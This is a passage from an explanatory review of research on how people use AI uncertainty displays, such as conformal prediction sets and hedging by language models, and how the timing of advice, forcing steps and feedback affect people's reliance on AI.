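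Most of the benefit came from sets with one label, where people were most accurate. In a follow-up, another 50 people did the emotions task with longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels, and scored 56.9%. They were about as accurate as the first group on sets of the same length, but they saw fewer one-label sets. Cresswell and colleagues also repeated the object task with a weaker model, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time. Replacing it with the stronger model helped people with conformal sets much more than people with lists of three. A better model produces more one-label sets, whereas a list of three always contains at least two wrong answers.

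On the emotions and names tasks, people with sets still did worse than the AI's top answer. On the emotions task, they were wrong about 41% of the time but chose a label outside the set only about 8% of the time, so most of their mistakes came from picking a wrong label from the set. The researchers had hidden the order and probabilities of the labels, so people couldn't see which label the AI ranked highest. On the object task, people with sets beat both the AI and people working alone. This fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, because people were already better than the AI at recognising the objects.

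This experiment is good evidence that a set is better than an unordered list of three. It doesn't show that a set is better than a single answer with a calibrated probability, because no participant saw that kind of answer.

### Easy, hard and distorted images

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. One group had no AI, one saw the model's top answer, one saw its top ten, and one saw a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. The top answer and the top ten included the model's probabilities, while the sets only listed the labels in order of likelihood.

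Each person saw four ordinary images and 12 that the researchers had heavily distorted with blur, snow or frost. The model had not trained on such images, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them. Half of the images were easy for the model and half were hard, meaning that it gave the true label a low probability. These are the estimated accuracies for some of the groups of images:

| Images | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
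|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, sets averaging 8 labels | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, sets averaging 30 labels | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, sets averaging 91 labels | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

For the easy distorted images, all three displays always contained the right label, but people who saw prediction sets were about ten percentage points less accurate than people who saw one answer. This may be because the lists were longer or because they lacked probabilities, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

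The sets did best on the hard distorted images, mainly because the other displays rarely contained the right label. The model's top answer was right for only one of these 20 images, and its top ten contained the right label for eight. The sets were long enough to contain it for 18. But beating the other displays doesn't always make the sets worth showing. On the images whose sets averaged 91 labels, people without AI scored 52.2%, about the same as people with sets. The sets helped a lot on the images with shorter sets, where people without AI scored only 23.6%.

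Across all the images, people scored 41% without AI, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets. These averages depend on an unusual mix in which three-quarters of the images were badly distorted. Among 25,000 ordinary images, 56% had sets with at most one label, so in normal use a set would often look much like a single answer.

In both experiments, shorter sets were generally more useful when coverage was the same. How much coverage is worth giving up for a shorter set depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) considers two extreme readers, and real people fall somewhere between them. The first reader always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, and the second picks a label from the set at random. Suppose a designer can show either one label that is right 70% of the time or five labels that include the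 right one 95% of the time. The longer set raises the first reader's accuracy from 70% to 95% but cuts the second reader's from 70% to 19%.

### Making people choose from the set

People who can ignore a prediction set still have to decide when to trust it. A designer can remove this decision by requiring them to choose a label from the set. Some aircraft similarly have automatic systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions.

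*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgements about which of 16 categories an image belonged to. The AI alone was right 84.8% of the time. The strict version let people choose only from the set, while the lenient version also let them select "Other" and then pick any category.

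People were more accurate with the strict version at every error rate that gave competitive results. Being allowed to choose an answer outside the set helps when the right answer is missing from it and the person knows that. But people more often rejected the right answer in the set for a wrong one outside it. An ideal reasoner would never do better with fewer options, so the restriction helps only because people often leave the set when they shouldn't.

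In the strict version, the designer can choose α to control how often the AI misleads people. With a small α, the set rarely excludes the right answer but contains more wrong answers for people to reject. The best α depends on how well people choose from sets of different sizes, so the designer has to find it by watching them choose.

Trying every possible cutoff separately would take a lot of data. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez need less because they assume that anyone who picks the right label from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that contained it. Each answer then gives information about many cutoffs. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, who sees only one version of the list, but people were more accurate on average with shorter lists that contained the answer. The researchers' method found a value of α very close to the best one after 1,080 judgements.

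When the set lacks the right answer, the restriction forces even an expert who knows that answer to give a wrong one. At an α of 0.05, the set lacks the right answer in about 5% of cases. Average accuracy may still rise, but the errors can affect mostly certain groups of people. In the hospital example, the system would force a wrong diagnosis on 65 of the 100 patients with rare conditions. Even a doctor who knows the result of a test at another hospital couldn't use it to choose a diagnosis that isn't listed.

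A strict set with only one label also leaves the person nothing to decide, so the AI has in effect automated the case even if the person clicks the answer. If the set is empty, the designer can let people choose from every label without reducing coverage, because an empty set never contains the right answer.

This experiment tested members of the public labelling everyday images, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say researchers should repeat it with experts such as doctors. Experts may be better at knowing when to choose an answer outside the set, which would make the restriction less useful. The errors the restriction forces could also be much more serious. For diagnosis, a lenient set might be a safer compromise if doctors were asked to give a reason for choosing an answer outside it, but this experiment didn't test that.

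### The most accurate set can leave out the likeliest answer

Conformal prediction includes labels in order of likelihood, so a set never contains the model's second choice without its first. De Toni, Okati and colleagues show in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) that this isn't always best for people who have to choose from the set. Their example has three possible labels, here called A, B and C:

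| True label | Probability | What the person chooses when offered all three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | A, B or C, equally often |
| B | 0.35 | B 60% of the time, A 40% |
| C | 0.25 | C 60% of the time, A 40% |

The person often mistakes B and C for A, but never confuses B and C when one of them is the truth. If the set contains only B and C, the person gets every case of B and C right and every case of A wrong, for an accuracy of 0.35 + 0.25 = 60%. Conformal prediction could never produce this set, because it leaves out the likeliest label. The sets it could produce do worse:

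| Set | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

So a designer with an accurate model and a valid coverage guarantee still needs to know which labels people confuse to find the most useful set. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding this set is NP-hard even with that knowledge, so no method can find it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which is an open question in computer science. With 16 labels, a computer can compare all 65,535 possible sets, but with 1,000 labels there are far too many.

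De Toni and colleagues propose a shortcut that builds a set by repeatedly adding the label that most improves the person's estimated accuracy. They prove that the person's estimated accuracy with these sets is at least as high as with the usual conformal sets. In simulations, the shortcut did better than conformal prediction and came close to the best possible sets. The simulations used a simple model of how people choose, based on the mistakes they make without help, so the real gain depends on whether people make similar mistakes when choosing from a list.

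If A is a dangerous disease, the most accurate set guarantees that the doctor will miss it in the 40% of patients who have it. To protect those patients, a designer would need to give each kind of mistake its own penalty or require a minimum coverage for A.

### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues object more broadly that a set often lacks the information people need to make a decision. Suppose the three labels in the earlier worked example are eczema, psoriasis and skin cancer, and their calibrated probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The set contains only eczema and psoriasis. But Anna should have a biopsy, because her threshold for one is 0.1 and the set leaves out a skin cancer risk twice that high.

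Raising the target coverage to 90% would put cancer back in the set, because the cutoff would rise to 0.90 and every label with a probability of at least 0.10 would stay. But the doctor still couldn't tell from the set whether the risk of cancer was 12% or 80%. Hullman and colleagues conclude that someone who wants the lowest expected cost has no single best way to use a set. Someone with a calibrated probability and no private information does have a best way to use it, which is to compare it with the cost threshold.

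People seem to use sets in different ways. In the image experiment, about 39% of those with sets said they looked at the list first and then assessed it, which narrows the options. About 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked whether it was on the list. Using the list to confirm an answer might make someone too confident, since a long list can contain many wrong answers.

The coverage rate also doesn't account for information that a person has and the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to think that a particular set is wrong. Once the doctor's evidence is included, the chance that the set contains the right answer may differ from the coverage rate. Calibrated probabilities have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer them.

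Hullman and colleagues also argue that the measured benefits are small, citing an advantage of only 4 percentage points on distorted images in a study by Zhang and colleagues that Hullman co-wrote. That figure fits the average across all the distorted images, where sets did about 6 points worse than the top ten on easy images and 9 to 21 points better on hard ones. The average is the right figure for a designer who has to use one display for every image, but a system that could tell which images were hard might gain much more by showing sets only for those.

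### When a set is enough to act on

Sets are more useful to people who want to guard against the worst outcome. Hullman and colleagues describe a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that such a person should consider only the labels in the set and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. If cancer is in the set, waiting could do 9 units of harm and a biopsy at most 1, so the doctor should order the biopsy. This rule doesn't need probabilities, but it can lead to many needless biopsies if cancer is often in the set.

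*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) also accounts for the chance that the set is wrong. Its method chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst probabilities that the coverage guarantee allows. Suppose the set doesn't contain cancer and 80% coverage holds for patients with this set. Up to 20% of them could then have cancer, so the expected loss from waiting could be as high as 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units. The loss from a biopsy is at most 1, so the doctor should order one even though cancer isn't in the set. At 95% coverage, the expected loss from waiting is at most 0.45, and waiting becomes the safer choice.

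This gives sets a well-defined use and gives designers a way to choose the coverage. With these losses, a set can justify waiting only if its coverage is above about 89%. But that coverage must hold for the patients in question, which the standard guarantee doesn't ensure. The rule is also more cautious than necessary for a doctor who has good probabilities. It suits cases where the model's probabilities are unreliable and a serious mistake would be very harmful.

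These replies weaken the claim that prediction sets have no clear use, but they don't show that people decide better with the sets. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), citing Hullman and colleagues, notes that a gap remains between progress on the methods and their practical impact.

### Starting with the person's own list

A prediction set could also draw on what the person knows. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the person first lists the answers they consider plausible. The AI then removes answers it rates as very unlikely and adds likely ones the person missed.

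The method has two cutoffs instead of one. Suppose it keeps a diagnosis from the doctor's list if the AI gives it a probability of at least 0.05, but adds a new diagnosis only if its probability is at least 0.40. The doctor lists a blood clot and asthma, and the AI gives pneumonia 0.55, heart failure 0.30, a clot 0.12 and asthma 0.03. The final set contains the clot and pneumonia. Heart failure stays out even though the AI gives it a higher probability than the clot, because the method also treats the doctor's opinion as evidence.

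The designer finds the two cutoffs by splitting the calibration cases according to whether the person's list contained the right answer, then applying the usual conformal steps to each group. This gives separate guarantees on how often the AI will remove a right answer from the list and how often it will add one that was missing. If a doctor's list is right 71% of the time, and the AI keeps 98% of those right answers and adds 70% of the missing ones, coverage rises to 0.71 × 0.98 + 0.29 × 0.70, or about 90%.

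Noorani and colleagues tested the method on artificial patient records with two of OpenAI's language models. A rule-based diagnostic system supplied the "doctor's" list, which contained either its top diagnosis or its top two. Each cell shows the coverage and the average number of diagnoses:

| Model and length of first list | First list | Combined set | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
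| GPT-4o, two | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |
| GPT-5, one | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| GPT-5, two | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

The combined sets were shorter than the AI's own sets at the same or higher coverage, so the first list added useful information. It added much less to the stronger model. A first list of one diagnosis shortened GPT-4o's sets by 1.80 diagnoses and GPT-5's by only 0.17. Today's models are stronger, so the gain might now be even smaller unless the doctor has information the AI lacks.

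The method partly answers the objection about private information, because the doctor can put a diagnosis on the list for reasons the AI doesn't know. But the AI can still remove it, and the final set doesn't show which diagnosis is most likely. Noorani and colleagues measured coverage and length, but nobody in these tests had to choose a diagnosis from the final set. A real doctor might also write a different list if they knew the AI would edit it.

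### Narrowing the choice of actions

In many jobs, people make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested limiting people's choices in a game about fighting wildfires. At each step, the system blocked some of the burning squares on a map, and players chose which of the remaining ones to deal with.

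The AI scores every action, and the system rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The system then lets the player pick any action whose score is within a chosen distance of the best. If the scores are 1, 0.93, 0.70 and 0 and the distance is 0.1, the player can pick either of the first two. At a distance of 1, the player has every option, and at 0 the AI in effect makes the decision. The system also adds a small random amount to every score except the best, so that a slight change in the distance changes the results only slightly. This makes it easier to find the best distance by trying different values with real players.

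In this game, the designer chooses the distance that leads to the best total score. The sets aren't conformal and have no coverage guarantee, since an action in a long game is rarely just right or wrong. Choosing the distance by score avoids one of Hullman and colleagues' objections, because the designer optimises the quality of people's decisions rather than the coverage of the sets.

The study's 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. With the restricted choices, they scored about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI alone. This is complementarity on a task where the AI was much better than unaided people. The 2024 meta-analysis found that on such tasks, people with AI usually do worse than the AI alone. The restriction probably helps because it prevents people's worst mistakes but still lets them overrule the AI when several actions look almost equally good.

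The gain over full automation was small, and an organisation would have to weigh it against the cost of having a person make every decision. The gain also depends on finding the right distance, which may change if the AI improves or less experienced people join. The designer would then have to search for it again.

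## Uncertainty expressed in words by language models

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can express doubt in words, as in "I'm not sure, but this is probably eczema." People can notice this warning without understanding percentages. But the warning is useful only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and a model's wording can be a poor guide to how reliable its answer is.

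### Where to find a model's uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the highest probability among the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's confidence. When the answer is a name or a phrase, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability it gives to "true" as its confidence.

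Other methods need only the model's text. A user can ask the model to state a percentage, or ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. The simplest method is to look for hedges such as "probably" in the answer.

These methods can disagree because they measure different things. A word may have a low token probability only because several other words would have worked just as well. Comparing repeated answers measures consistency, but a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time. Stated percentages and hedges are also generated text, so they depend on which phrases training encouraged. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Relying on the Unreliable* that training on human ratings can make models sound too certain, because it penalises expressions of doubt.

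Stated percentages also tend to be round numbers such as 80% or 95%, probably because models are trained on human writing, in which people rarely claim to be 83% sure. If a model gives 90% for most of its answers, a reader can't use the number to decide which ones to check.

The confidence a model states when asked can differ greatly from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied 554 moves that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made in a puzzle game. The model's token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each possible move was to be right, its average confidence in the move it had made was 55%. The model's moves were right 53% of the time.

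How much a language model hedges is only loosely related to other signs of its uncertainty. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found only a moderate correlation between how uncertain a model sounded and its uncertainty about the meaning of its answer. A mismatch between the two predicted false answers better than uncertainty about meaning alone. They also found a feature inside the models that controls hedging, and adjusting it reduced confident false answers to short questions by about 30%.

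Token probabilities take little computation to use, but Poelitz and colleagues couldn't get them for the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Asking for many answers works with any model but multiplies the computation needed.

### What readers infer from an answer

Most people see only the text a language model writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from this text whether the model is right. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, measured from token probabilities.

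They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.3. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score no better than a coin flip has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration.

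The 122 people who saw the models' ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance:

| Model | Type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Steyvers and colleagues included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to easier questions might reasonably have expected better.

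For another 179 people, the researchers varied whether the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers took the hedges into account, but they also had more confidence in longer explanations. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

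Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the responses where it already did. Readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on one.

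Better estimates also didn't lead to better decisions. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments then chose an answer themselves, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their choices more accurate. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found the same problem with confidence scores in their income experiment.

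### "I'm not sure, but"

People can sometimes look up what they don't know. In a September 2023 experiment for *I’m Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Most participants also saw AI answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four.

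For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw general hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The results were:

| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

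People were significantly more accurate when the AI hedged in the first person than when it didn't hedge at all. General hedges produced a smaller gain, which could be due to chance. On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 33% of the time with the unhedged AI and 65% of the time without any AI, so hedges had a lot of over-reliance to reduce.

But the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by making people warier of an AI that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, people corrected 52% of the hedged wrong answers and 44% of the unhedged ones. The group that never saw a hedge corrected 33%, which suggests that seeing hedges made people more careful even with the unhedged answers.

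General wariness is less useful when the AI is usually right. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, hedging answers at random would lower accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. This threshold is rough because the estimates are noisy, but current models would probably be well above it on questions like these.

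Hedges can also make people less willing to use a system. On a five-point scale, participants' willingness was 2.9 with first-person hedges and 3.3 without hedges, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging.

In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee tested three levels of expressed uncertainty in a language model's advice to 156 people playing the word-guessing game Codenames. The medium level led to the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the advice was accurate. This level was plain text, and *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes the result on satisfaction as a preference for plain advice over advice with added hedges or "boosters" (phrases that express certainty). The study is therefore better evidence against adding such phrases to every answer than for mild hedging.

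### Uncertainty about parts of an answer

A long answer can contain both reliable and wrong sentences, so a single hedge may not show readers which ones to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty help in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web.

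One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. The model stated the percentages itself, while the shading came from token probabilities.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
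|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because the unshaded words looked like facts that somebody had already checked. A low token probability can also reflect a choice between synonyms, so some shaded words may not have been worth checking.

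The diagram led people to check answers less often. Those who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. That is risky because the percentages came from the same model as the answer and could be wrong for the same reasons.

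With the diagram, people checked less but chose better what to check, searching the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People who saw one percentage for the whole answer reported searching on a little over 50% of questions when the AI was wrong and just under 40% when it was right. But the group without any uncertainty display also reported more searching when the AI was wrong (57% compared with 48%), though that difference could be chance, so it is unclear how much the percentage helped people choose what to check.

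Even well-aimed checking often failed, because the questions were hard and many participants couldn't find or recognise the right answer. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers measured uncertainty, so the study can't isolate the effect of detail. *U-Lens* (2026) adds that readers of long answers, after noticing the uncertain parts, still have to work out which of them matter for their task.

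### Asking for help

A model can also deal with its uncertainty by asking a question. In the puzzle game that Poelitz and colleagues used for their September 2026 study, a person sees a pattern of four blocks and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI can see 24 pieces, many of them similar, but not the pattern. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces match that description, the AI should ask which one.

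The researchers gave recorded instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and asked each model for the probability that the person meant each piece. They summarised the answers as belief entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread:

**H = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + … + p₂₄ × ln p₂₄)**

Here p₁ is the probability of the first piece, and so on. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one piece, 0.69 when it gives two pieces a probability of one half each, and 3.18 when all 24 are equally likely.

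GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were all more likely to hold back or ask a question when their entropy was high, but they rarely asked. When they saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked a question in response to 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 to 6.2% and GPT-5 to 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were fairly well placed, since it asked one for 22% of the instructions that the AI in the original game had got wrong and 11% of those that AI had got right. When the researchers described the pieces in text instead, this difference nearly disappeared.

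When the models did place a piece, belief entropy barely separated wrong moves from right ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 across models, where 0.5 is chance. A rule to hedge whenever entropy was above its median would have applied to 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also to 41% to 48% of the right ones. These figures exclude the turns on which the models held back, which tended to have high entropy, so they may understate how informative entropy is overall.

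Similar-looking pieces explain part of the problem. Vague instructions made the models less accurate and, appropriately, less certain. But adding pieces that looked like the right one raised the error rate from 19% to 50% while hardly changing the entropy. A model often put most of its probability on a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones, and was then almost as confident as it would have been in the right piece.

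To find out what people gain from hearing about uncertainty, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of GPT-4.1's moves and asked how they would respond. Only 36% of these moves were right. Some participants saw the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction. Others also saw a precise description of the piece it had placed, with or without hedges, and one group saw the original messages and the board itself. The last column combines the two acceptance rates into the number of moves out of 100 that people would have judged correctly:

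| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43 |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, hedges based on entropy | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68 |

When researchers used the right answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves, the hedges helped people almost as much as seeing the board. No real system could place hedges this way. Hedges based on the model's own entropy did no better than the description alone. They fell on wrong moves 69% of the time, but 64% of all the moves were wrong, so random hedges would have fallen on wrong moves nearly as often. People accepted right moves 49% of the time when the moves carried one of these hedges, compared with 87% when people saw only the description.

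Poelitz and colleagues conclude that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good. This may be true, but the differences between those hedges and the description alone were small enough to be due to chance. Participants were also judging recordings, whereas in a live game even a badly placed hedge might be worthwhile if it prompted the person to give a clearer instruction.

### How often a model should hedge

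A model that never hedges gives readers no warning, and people tend to accept fluent answers. Kim and colleagues mention a lawyer whose 2023 legal brief included court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Hedging on every answer is no more informative, because readers still can't tell which answers to check. The standing notice on many chatbots that they can make mistakes has the same problem.

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong. The table compares four ways to hedge, the last of which uses the best figures from the entropy rule in the puzzle game:

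| When the model hedges | Hedged answers that are wrong | Other answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 20% |
| Always | 20% | – |
| On 15 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 60% | 7% |
| On 68% of wrong answers and 41% of right ones | 29% | 12% |

If a reader checks every hedged answer, the third model gives them 25 answers to check, which include 15 of the 20 errors. The last model gives them about 46 answers to check, which include about 14 errors.

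Whether a hedge should change what the reader does also depends on how the harm from a wrong answer compares with the effort of checking. If acting on a wrong answer is nine times as bad as checking an answer, and checks always find the error, it is worth checking any answer with more than an 11% chance of being wrong. The third model's reader can skip checking the 75 answers without a hedge. The last model's reader should check every answer, hedged or not, since even those without a hedge are wrong 12% of the time.

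Until models can hedge more accurately, it may be more useful for them to give people something to check. In the puzzle game, when the model described the piece precisely, people accepted 57% of wrong moves instead of 78%, and they didn't reject more of the right ones. This worked even though the model couldn't tell which of its moves were wrong, because people could compare the description with the piece they had meant.

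## Timing, feedback, second opinions and liability

A doctor can see an AI's prediction before reading a patient's notes, or only after writing down a diagnosis. Seeing it first may save time, but the prediction can act as an anchor, pulling the doctor's later judgements towards it. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis first forms a view before the AI can influence it, but may then defend that view against better advice.

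### Advice before or after a first answer

Information influences people more when they see it early. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment, not about AI advice, in which people saw an anchor number either before or after some background information, then made an estimate. If the true value were 100 and the anchor 200, the average results would correspond to estimates of about 149 when the anchor came first and 132 when it came second. Neither group gave an initial answer before seeing the anchor, so reading the case before seeing the advice may reduce the advice's influence even if people don't answer first.

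Advice still strongly influences people who have already answered. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) moved, on average, about halfway from their own first assessment to the AI's, and the AI influenced them more when they were short of time. Moving halfway is the best policy for someone who is as accurate as the AI and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's.

In a small follow-up analysis of 27 people doing visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that people were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were more confident in their own first answer. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale cut the odds of switching by 42%. The analysis controlled for whether the first answer and the AI's answer were right, so this wasn't only because confident people were right more often.

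### Forcing steps

A cognitive forcing function is a step that stops people from accepting advice automatically, for example by delaying the advice or making them answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential early test, found that people followed wrong advice less often with forcing steps than with explanations alone. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the steps.

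Later results are mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made people better at predicting diabetes. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The steps did least for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that some researchers have found that forcing steps make people defer to the AI more.

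In one trial, showing doctors the AI's advice first worked at least as well as showing it after they had answered. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, doctors saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, they answered first using conventional resources, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also summarized where it and the doctor disagreed.

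| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, which matter most in practice, and this difference was statistically significant. Everett and colleagues call their results exploratory, and the trial was too small to detect a modest overall difference.

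The result makes sense if the order mainly changes how much influence the AI has. This AI was much better than the unaided doctors, so giving it more influence improved the results. Forcing steps, like hedges placed at random, can also make people warier of right advice. If they do, they help less the more often the AI is right. As models improve, forcing steps need to become more selective to be worth using.

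The order also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's first diagnoses. It included all three in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the doctor did. The AI had probably anchored on the doctor's answer, which was in the text it received. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

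Making advice easier to check can also reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided.

### Learning from feedback

People could learn when to trust an AI by finding out afterwards whether it was right, but few experiments give them the chance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers during the main task. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

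Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. A positive number means that people with the AI did better than the better of the two alone, and the brackets show 95% intervals:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where people saw explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

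When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. This is plausible, because people who see the AI's reasons as well as the outcomes can learn which kinds of reasoning tend to fail, in addition to how often the AI is right overall.

But the evidence is weak. Both estimates with feedback could be zero, and the results that combined feedback with explanations come from only four papers. No paper in the set compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the tasks may explain the result. The effect kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the other factors in the original meta-analysis.

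### When feedback doesn't correct the AI

Feedback helped much less in two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). Each of 223 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an untested drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half of each physician's patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. Immediately after each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

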